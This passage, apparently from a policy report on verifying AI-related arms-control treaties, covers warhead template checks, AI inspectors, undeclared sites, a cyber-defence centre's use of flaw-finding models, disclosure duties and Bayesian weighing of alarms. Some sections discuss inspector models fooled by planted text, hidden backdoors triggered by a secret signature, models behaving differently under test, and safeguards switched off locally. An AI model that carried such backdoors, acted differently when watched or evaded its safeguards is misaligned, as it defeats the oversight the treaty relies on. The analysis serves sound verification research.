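4. Both parties watch as a neutron beam passes through each warhead, and then they count the bubbles.

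Every detector behind a genuine warhead shows about 1,200 bubbles, so the counts reveal nothing about the design. If a fake let through enough neutrons to make 800 bubbles in one detector, the 500 already there would bring the total to 1,300. Random variation in a count of 1,200 is only about 35, so the inspectors would probably notice the difference.

The random choice matters because the owner could prepare detectors to match a fake. Suppose the owner presents nine fakes and one genuine reference, with nine false sets of detectors and one true set. The true set has a one-in-ten chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead, in which case everything matches. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which might still pass the test 10% of the time. The owner's chance of escaping detection is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, and repeated tests would lower it.

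The experiment used aluminium and steel cubes, not warheads. The method clearly detected three of four altered arrangements. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was borderline. Princeton University (2016) said the unresolved questions included how to obtain a warhead for comparison and confirm that it is genuine.

The neighbour could use the method on interceptors in their canisters if it had a reference interceptor that it knew could not reach the far shore. The method is much less useful for AI models. Inspectors can already compare fingerprints to tell whether two models are identical without seeing either, but they have no general-purpose model that everyone agrees cannot plan an attack. Matching a model of unknown ability would not show that the inspected model cannot plan one.

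### Test facilities and AI inspectors

Harack and colleagues propose running tests on secret material in a data centre that both sides have verified. The prover would bring its tracking model, the neighbour would bring its private test questions, and only the scores would leave the building. Each side would have to trust the facility not to leak its secrets, so both would need to inspect the computers and the building. A fingerprint could confirm that the tested model was the one on the coast.

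For rules on AI-enabled weapons, Harack and colleagues rate verifiability as "very limited" now and only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

An AI inspector could do work that needs more judgement. It might read all of a site's code, wiring plans and firing logs on a closed computer, answer an agreed question such as "Can any order reach a launcher without passing through the gate?", and then have its memory erased. The neighbour would get an answer based on far more evidence than the prover would show a human inspector.

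The prover would have to trust that the answers gave nothing else away. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret when combined. If a radar is blind in one direction, nine such answers are enough to locate that direction to within a degree, because they can distinguish 512 possibilities and a circle has only 360 degrees. The two governments should therefore fix the questions in advance and allow no free text in the report.

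The neighbour would have to trust that nobody could fool the AI inspector. The prover supplies everything the inspector reads and could plant false wiring plans or text written to mislead it. The party that trained the inspector could also have given it undetectable hidden behaviour, such as approving any site whose files contained a secret signature.

Neither government should accept an AI inspector built by the other alone. Each could supply one, and human inspectors would look at the part in question if either AI reported a violation. The inspecting government might build its AI to raise false alarms about whatever its spies wanted to see, so the treaty would have to limit these follow-up visits. The two AIs should also be built on different models, since two versions of the same model could make the same mistakes.

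### Systems that nobody declared

Even a perfect inspection of all 200 declared launchers would not reveal ten more that the prover kept in an inland warehouse.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile. In May 2026, after the government that made the declaration had fallen, inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared chemical munitions at undeclared locations (AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). In March, a UN official had told the Security Council that more than a hundred other sites may have been involved (Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026)).

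For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the states that had granted it wider access. For another 61 of these states, it drew this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material. Wider access can reveal undeclared activity. For example, IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran after visits in 2019 and 2020.

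The neighbour can also use national technical means. Satellites can find large launchers in the open, new shelters and rocket tests, and receivers can pick up a radar once it transmits. These methods work best if the treaty makes an object's mere presence a violation, because the neighbour then doesn't have to work out what the object is for. Under New START, every missile had its own identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, so the United States knew when to look with its satellites. The coastal treaty could similarly make any air-defence launcher seen away from a declared site a violation unless the prover had announced the move.

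The treaty could also prohibit hiding equipment from the other side's satellites or interfering with those satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted seven bans on concealment and ten on interference, all in treaties between two parties. Even with such bans, satellites are a poor substitute for visits. *After New START* (2026) notes that the United States now has to rely mainly on satellites to assess Russian nuclear forces, with less confidence than inspections gave.

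Satellites are least useful for verifying AI. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might hide or disperse its data centres, and that finding one would reveal little about what it does. For years after the Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. A model that plans raids on the neighbour's airfields would be far easier to hide than these physical programmes, because it could run on one computer in an office with no connection to the coast.

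## Cyber defence as a worked case

At the coastal sites, distance and the missiles' range limit what the prover can do even if it replaces all the software. A cyber unit has no such limits, because its effector is a program that changes other computers. Suppose the same prover runs a military centre that protects 40,000 computers on its own networks. Sixty analysts there use a general-purpose model, and the prover declares that the centre only hardens these networks against attack.

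The work has six steps. A flaw here means a mistake in a program that an intruder could use, and a patch is the corrected code.

| Step | What it produces | Can the prover use it against the neighbour? |
|---|---|---|
| Map the network | A list of the prover's computers and software | Hardly, since it describes the wrong network |
| Find a flaw | A description of the mistake | Yes, if the neighbour runs the same program |
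| Confirm it | An input that triggers the flaw | Yes, and it saves an attacker work |
| Write a patch | Corrected code | Yes, because comparing it with the old code shows where the flaw was |
| Install the patch | Safer computers | Indirectly, since the neighbour can no longer reply with the same attack |
| Watch for intrusions | Alerts and records of intruders' methods | Sometimes, if the prover copies the methods |

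The output can be used for attack from the second step, before the centre has protected anything. Rival governments buy many of the same operating systems, browsers and routers as the prover, so a flaw in one of these exposes them too, unlike a flaw in a program that only the prover runs.

### How far the abilities overlap

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release and gave it instead to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the scheme, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic acknowledged that the same abilities make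 such models both dangerous and valuable for repairing software.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at the two abilities separately. On about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence range of 3 to 13 months. In a simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no other model succeeded.

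The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose sharply after April, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

A treaty could try to allow finding flaws but ban exploiting them. This would leave the prover with more false alarms to check, because a model that can build an exploit can also check that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this ability partly explains Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms. Suppose a model without it reports 1,000 suspected flaws, of which 100 are real, and an engineer needs four hours to check each one. Checking them all would take 4,000 hours. If a model with the ability reports the same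 100 real flaws among 125 suspected ones, checking would take 500 hours.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, suggests a less burdensome line. It scored finding and patching separately, and the finalists' automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. Teams could prove they had found a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it, without building a full attack. The centre could work under the same rule, but the rule would restrain the prover less each year, because AI has made it much easier to turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from 8. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, it built 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

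No publicly known model can patch flaws without also being able to exploit them. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model also came close to the best American models at developing exploits. Some of the practice may have involved exploits, so this doesn't prove that learning to find flaws also teaches a model to exploit them. A model trained only on patches would still have to work out what each flaw lets an intruder do before it could tell whether its patch was complete.

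### One model with two sets of safeguards

Companies have restricted who can use the ability rather than removing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one underlying model in June. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards passed requests on some risky topics to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5, which was for a small group of defenders. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the versions released in November follow the same pattern, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI likewise limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

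This works for a company that keeps the weights on its own computers and can cut off a customer, but the prover would have the weights in its own building. Suppose inspectors set the centre's model 200 exploit tasks, and it completes 2 with its safeguards on and 120 with them off. The first result describes the centre on the day of the visit, but the second is what matters under Nitze's standard, because the prover could switch the safeguards off in minutes. Attestation would therefore have to cover the filters and the request-routing program as well as the weights.

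A capability test has a more basic problem here. On the coast, the neighbour could ask for a small model that only sorts radar tracks. But the centre needs a model that can find flaws, which is the ability that worries the neighbour, so an honest prover's model should do well on the test. Inspectors would also struggle to show that a model was good only at defence, since only one of the test sets in Epoch AI's review was explicitly about defence.

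### Controlling where the centre can act

A verified gate like the coastal one could limit the centre's outgoing traffic to the 40,000 declared computers. A one-way link could bring in new software and warnings from outside. The model then couldn't probe or attack the neighbour's networks from the centre, however capable it was.

The gap is in the installation step. The centre is allowed to change programs on 40,000 computers, many connected to the internet, and a false "patch" could turn one into a base for an attack. The gate should therefore record each patch's fingerprint before letting it through, and the prover should keep a copy for inspectors to examine later. Inspectors would still have to recognise a malicious patch among thousands of ordinary ones.

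Attestation could confirm that the gate and the approved model were running, and visiting inspectors could look for a second cable and for copies of other people's networks. A defensive centre needs test copies of its own systems, but it has little reason to keep a working copy of the software that controls the neighbour's power grid. An attack on a particular network usually requires detailed knowledge of it, so such a copy would be strong evidence of a violation, although a careful prover would keep it in another building.

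None of these checks would stop one of the centre's sixty analysts from remembering a flaw after going home in the evening, and a search at the door can't detect what someone has memorised. An attacker may not need a full description. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of what it was about.

Knowledge can also leak in a file. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool for attacking Windows that is widely attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry worm used the tool to infect more than 200,000 unpatched computers.

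Replaying the model's logs would help inspectors find runs in which it wrote an exploit. But a run that finds a flaw looks the same whether the prover means to fix the flaw or use it. The logs are also far more sensitive than those of a radar site. If the centre finds 100 flaws a month and takes a month to fix each one, about 100 are open at any time, and an inspector who read the current logs would learn about 100 possible ways into the prover's military networks. The prover could reasonably insist on a closed replay, or on waiting until it had fixed the flaws. If it waited, the neighbour would get the evidence after the period when the flaws were most useful for attack.

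### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

A recent discovery shows how testing one's own protections can reveal how to attack everyone else's. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

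The companies had a defensive reason for the tests, since finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But they treated the results as dangerous, reporting them to the US government, restricting access to them and withholding the methods. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that those attacks did not affect any system in use.

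Suppose the prover's centre made a discovery like the one in December. Inspectors who found the papers could not tell whether the prover wanted to replace its own codes or read the neighbour's messages, because in either case it would keep the papers secret and hurry to change its own systems. A public warning would be better evidence of defensive intent, because each foreign network that changes its codes is one fewer that the prover could attack. The US government gave such a warning in December when it called for a faster move to the post-quantum standards.

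The neighbour might not believe a warning without proof. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. But a prover that shared the code as proof would give its rival a working attack.

### A duty to disclose and patch

The best response is to make knowledge of flaws lose its value quickly. The treaty could require the centre to report every flaw it finds in shared software to the software's maker within seven days, and to publish the details once a fix is out. After the neighbour installed the fix, the prover could no longer use that flaw against it, even if the prover's analysts remembered the details.

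Software makers can already handle large numbers of reports of security flaws. An earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Anthropic reports that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. With access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). A small volunteer project would find it much harder to keep up that pace.

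The neighbour could check the duty in four steps:

1. When the centre finds a flaw, it writes a dated report, adds a long random number and publishes the fingerprint.
2. The software's maker confirms when it received the report.
3. After the fix is out, the centre publishes the report, and anyone can compare it with the fingerprint.
4. The neighbour picks old log entries at random, has them replayed in a closed facility, and checks that every flaw in them has a fingerprint.

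Project Glasswing is a precedent for publishing fingerprints. In April, Anthropic published them for many flaws that nobody had yet fixed and promised to reveal the details afterwards.

Fingerprints and receipts show that the prover reported certain flaws on time, but only the replay can reveal that it withheld others. Suppose the centre finds 1,000 flaws a year, each in a separate run, and the neighbour replays 10% of the runs. If the prover withholds 20 flaws, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it withholds two, the chance is 19%. If it withholds only one, the chance is 10%, and one good flaw may be enough to get into an important network.

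Cryptography can't close this gap either. In 2021, researchers in a DARPA programme showed that someone can prove they know of a flaw without revealing it, but no such method can prove that they don't know of another. Governments also choose to keep some flaws secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that it reviewed internally, but it didn't say whether it had used any of them before disclosing them. At that rate, a centre that found 1,000 flaws would keep up to 90.

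Even full compliance leaves a period in which the prover has the advantage. Suppose it finds a flaw on day 0 and protects its own computers on day 1. It reports the flaw on day 7, the maker releases a fix on day 60, and the neighbour finishes installing it on day 70. For 69 days the prover could use the flaw without being vulnerable to it. A shorter deadline would help, but the maker needs time to write and test the fix.

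Publishing a security fix can put users at greater risk until they receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. With up to 48 hours per attempt, the model built attacks on six successive versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, excluding setup costs. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, and similar attempts on Google Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release them to users. This advice also suits the treaty, provided that both governments receive each fix at the same time.

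Flaws don't always stay secret until the fix is released. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, leaked in October 2026, and that attackers were trying to use them 12 hours before the fix came out.

A fixed deadline also works badly for weaknesses like those announced in December. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer. Forced publication after 90 days would expose everyone who had not yet moved, but if the treaty exempted such cases, the prover could claim the exemption for any weakness it wanted to keep. A prover that claims the exemption should therefore have to warn the public, within days, which systems to replace and what to use instead. The warning would give the neighbour a chance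 to protect itself without revealing how to carry out the attack.

### Models that anyone can download

The prover doesn't need the centre's model to look for flaws. It could download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it in another building. In October 2026 Barry compared the best open-weight and closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the two leading closed models, though they warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Still, anyone could by then download a model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April.

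The gap between open-weight and frontier models may be closing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model newer than GLM-5.3, was 93 days behind on 3 December (Raschka, 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

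Safeguards would not stop a government that had downloaded the weights from using the model for attacks. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. The model still did not refuse when Ament and colleagues used it to attack Firefox, although they had described the work as a security exercise. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

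The neighbour should therefore assume that the prover has at least the best open-weight model, whatever inspectors find at the centre. Limiting the centre's model would add little protection, but the gate would still prevent the centre from using its access to 40,000 computers in an attack. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies no longer think it possible to keep strong offensive abilities from malicious users, and want organisations to prepare. The neighbour can download the same models and use them to search its own networks for flaws, which doesn't depend on the prover's honesty.

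## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Better defences would give the neighbour less to fear, but the neighbour would still have to decide whether to believe the prover. The checks on the coast provide missile weights, signed fingerprints, test scores and satellite images, none of which is conclusive.

The IAEA has the same problem with nuclear material. According to its safeguards glossary (2022), it concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only after reviewing all the relevant information it has and finding no sign of missing declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material and activities anywhere else in the state. On the coast, inspectors would look for converted launchers, hidden functions at declared sites, and undeclared sites. Finding no sign of a violation is reassuring only if the inspectors would probably have noticed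 one.

### What a pass or an alarm is worth

Suppose the neighbour starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the prover is breaking the treaty. Its check catches 80% of violations and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

| | Pass | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover is violating | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Prover is complying | 855 | 45 | 900 |

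A pass therefore lowers the chance of a violation to 20 ÷ 875, or about 2.3%, and an alarm raises it to 80 ÷ 125, or 64%. That still leaves a 36% chance after an alarm that the prover has done nothing wrong.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which is a political judgement. Officials who began at 50% would put the chance of a violation at 94% after an alarm, while those who began at 1% would put it at 14%. Two ministries could therefore disagree about the same alarm without either making a mistake. Inspectors can at least measure the other two figures, by hiding violations at a mock site and counting how many their colleagues find.

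If the prover also passes a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks fail independently, the chance of a violation falls to about 0.5%:

(0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.005

Harack and colleagues do a similar calculation from the prover's side. A prover with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both, but only if the checks are independent. If the second check instead misses 90% of the violations the first one misses, passing it lowers the chance of a violation only from 2.3% to 2.2%.

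An average catch rate can also hide a gap in coverage. Harack and colleagues ask how much a verifier should worry if a system works perfectly but covers only 80% of the prover's computing. That system would catch 80% of violations if they happened in random places. But a prover that knew which computers were uncovered would use those, and the neighbour could repeat the check a hundred times without finding anything.

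### Checks that fail together

Many of the coastal checks rely on the same assumptions:

| Assumption | Checks that rely on it | How the prover could defeat them all | Evidence that doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key in the gate's chip is secret | Attestation, fingerprint checks during visits | Extract the key in a laboratory | Taking apart gate computers chosen at random |
| The radar data are accurate | The gate's four conditions, proofs about the tracking model, firing logs | Make the radars report ships as aircraft | The neighbour's own radar tracks |
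| The prover has declared everything | Random launcher inspections, cable tracing, log replays | Keep launchers or computers elsewhere | Satellite images, informants |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Tests by the neighbour, tests by a neutral laboratory | Hide the behaviour behind a secret signal | The missiles' range |

The first assumption is the weakest because the prover owns the chips. Ten correct answers from the same chip are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one. A missile's weight is better supporting evidence because it doesn't depend on whether a key was stolen.

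The IAEA has a useful method for choosing checks. It works out each plausible path by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, and plans checks along it. To attack a ship 80 km from the coast, the prover would have to bypass the gate and find the ship with something other than the coastal radar, which doesn't have the range. To be confident of a hit, it would also have to practise on targets at sea. Attestation might reveal the change to the gate, the neighbour's radars might detect the drone looking for ships, and its satellites might detect the practice. A stolen key would help the prover hide only the change to the gate.

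### Conversion time and warning time

The neighbour also needs its answer early enough. Nitze's standard needs one more term, because governments take time to decide what an alarm means:

detection time + decision time + response time < conversion time

Nuclear inspectors have struggled to decide whether their evidence is enough. The IAEA estimates that a fully prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Starting from spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium three to twelve. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) considered the 7-to-10-day estimate reasonable, because Los Alamos had probably made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the agency's goal was to detect the loss of this metal within a month, so a state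 could finish the components about three weeks before inspectors noticed. Cochran added that even a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to work.

On the coast, the prover could change either the hardware or the software. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | New hardware | New software |
|---|---|---|
| What the prover does | Refits the launchers for land-attack missiles | Replaces the gates' programs so that the sites can fire at ships |
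| Conversion time for all sites | 60 days | 8 hours |
| Decision time | 14 days | 1 hour |
| Response time | 20 days to disperse aircraft and reinforce ports | 5 hours for slow ships to get out of range |
| Time left for detection | 26 days | 2 hours |

Visits every 30 days would be frequent enough for the hardware if the neighbour could respond as soon as it detected the refit. Once it allows two weeks for a decision, visits can be at most 26 days apart, and even that assumes that the first visit after the refit begins will reveal it. If each visit has an 80% chance of doing so, and the misses are independent, the neighbour needs two visits in that time for a 96% chance of detection. That means one visit every 13 days. The general rule is:

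longest gap between checks = (conversion time − decision time − response time) ÷ number of checks needed

Checking the software twice in two hours would mean visiting each of the 50 sites every hour, or 1,200 visits a day. No inspectorate could manage that, but the gates could answer a remote challenge every ten minutes. Continuous monitoring can therefore give useful warning, provided that ministers decide within an hour and that moving the ships is enough. If the prover could finish in six hours instead of eight, no time would be left for detection.

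If the neighbour needed 20 days to prepare for the software change, even instant detection would come too late, and only a limit on hardware would help. The prover would need about 27 days to bypass missile igniters that work only with the gate's permission. But deciding and responding on the hardware timetable takes 34 days, which is a week too long. The neighbour would have to insist on a hardware lock that takes longer to bypass, or make some of its preparations in advance.

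### What follows an alarm

How certain the neighbour needs to be depends on the response. Suppose that moving its ships does it 1 unit of harm and prevents 20 units if the prover is about to attack. Moving them is worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If the neighbour treats any violation as a sign of a coming attack, it should keep the ships in place after a pass (a 2.3% chance of a violation) and move them after an alarm (64%). If leaving the treaty would prevent the same harm but do 15 units of its own, the threshold is 75%, so after one alarm the neighbour should look for more evidence before leaving. A second, independent alarm would raise the chance of a violation to about 97%.

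The treaty's drafters first have to decide whether inspections start automatically or only on request, which Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) list among the features that determine how strong verification is. On the coast, the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour could start the procedure whenever a gate's answer was wrong or missing.

Automatic triggers need a very low rate of false alarms. Fifty gates that each send an answer every ten minutes produce 7,200 answers a day, so if one answer in 10,000 were wrong because of a fault, there would be about five false alarms a week. Requiring two wrong answers in a row would reduce that to about one every 38 years if the faults were independent. But faults such as a broken cable often persist from one answer to the next, so the prover would still need a quick way to clear up innocent faults.

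The treaty could therefore give the prover 24 hours to explain an alarm and repair any fault. The explanation would be weak evidence of compliance, because a cheating prover would have one ready, so the neighbour's ships should stay out of range in the meantime.

If the explanation isn't convincing, inspectors would need special access to the site within a day or two. If their visit had the same error rates as the original check, a clean result would lower the chance of a violation only from 64% to 27%. If they could open the gate and examine every firing circuit, they might catch 98% of violations, and a clean result would lower the chance to 3.6%, which is low enough for the ships to return. Special access should therefore be more intrusive than a routine visit, and the prover should accept the terms before a crisis.

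A refusal to grant access is also evidence. If 90% of cheats and 20% of honest provers would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 64% to 89%. If honest provers would refuse just as often as cheats, a refusal doesn't change that probability. Iraq's obstruction before 2003 shows that a state without active weapons programmes may still keep inspectors out. A right to special access doesn't guarantee entry. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, but North Korea refused and announced the following month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

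A dispute body could then weigh the evidence. The ABM Treaty's joint commission failed to settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute for years, partly because neither side could outvote the other. A coastal commission should have a neutral chair and a deadline, such as the 14 days allowed for a decision on new hardware. Daley recommends a rapid challenge process with escalating consequences, such as extra inspections and then the loss of market access. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach. If the coastal commission missed its deadline, the treaty could automatically release the neighbour from some of its limits.

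### How much certainty to ask for

Harack and colleagues doubt that verification can offer much certainty about weapons. They estimate that five years of serious effort would raise their rating for agreements on AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited", while their rating for rules on computing in data centres would rise from "no" to "yes".

These ratings are judgements based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They also cover only rules about the AI inside a weapon, since Harack and colleagues set aside general limits on hardware and deployment. "Limited" is therefore a fair rating for a rule that bans models from planning strikes, but too low for a cap on missile range.

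Daley argues that improving one part of verification can make another worse. In the coastal case, the neighbour might acquire AI that finds violations in radar logs. The prover would then hand over fewer logs, fearing that the same AI could find its radars' blind spots. Critics in the neighbour's parliament would point to the missing logs and demand more access, which would alarm the prover further. Daley's example is a limit on training large AI models, but the argument applies at least as well to an air-defence site, where the secrets are more directly useful in an attack. The problem is smaller when verifying a missile's weight, which reveals little else.

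In the long debate over a complete nuclear test ban, which included the 1963 dispute over whether to have three or seven inspections a year, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavern. According to Daley, this was a real possibility, but opponents assumed the conditions that would make it easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do in secret. Science alone could not determine which standard to use.

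Governments have sometimes demanded certainty to avoid an agreement. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, from 1985, recounts that President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspections if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) draw on experience with nuclear weapons to warn against worst-case thinking, and argue that politics has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. If the neighbour assumes that the prover will convert every gate in minutes and attack at once, no treaty on the coastal sites will seem good enough. But without a treaty, the prover could openly put land-attack missiles on the coast. Worst-case assumptions are useful for setting the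 missiles' range limit, which has to hold whatever the prover intends, but they are a poor test of the whole treaty, which only has to leave the neighbour safer than it would be without one.

Joint trials could narrow the disagreement. Daley suggests experts test ways of cheating under agreed conditions and publish the success rates but not the methods. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Daley thinks AI will need much shorter cycles. For the coastal sites, trials could replace the invented 80% and 5% with measured rates, though the neighbour would still have to choose its own starting figure.

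### Whether better AI would help

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler expects advanced AI to help design verification that gives each side confidence and protects its legitimate secrets. A note to the essay makes a stronger claim: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." But the neighbour's AI can be properly positioned only if the prover lets it see the right computers and cables, and the two governments are arguing about that access. The prover would have advanced AI too, and Daley lists improved evasion among advanced AI's effects.

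AI would favour the neighbour most when the evidence is a mathematical proof. If an AI proves that the gate's program obeys its four conditions, a much simpler program can check the proof. It doesn't matter whose AI wrote it, because even the prover's AI can't produce a valid proof of something false. The neighbour could also use future AI to re-examine old satellite images and logs, so the prover would have to hide a violation from systems that don't exist yet. But those systems might also extract other secrets from the same records, which gives an honest prover another reason to withhold the records.

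AI helps the prover most by making it easier to forge consistent records and by shortening conversion times. The software changes for the 2008 satellite interception took about six weeks. If the neighbour needs 34 days to decide and respond, that leaves eight days to detect the change. If AI cut the work to three days, even continuous monitoring would give too little warning. The neighbour could use AI to analyse an alarm faster, but this wouldn't speed up its ships, and its ministers might still want days to decide. As AI improves, the neighbour should therefore rely less on how long software takes to write and more on limits that software can't change, such as how much fuel a missile carries.
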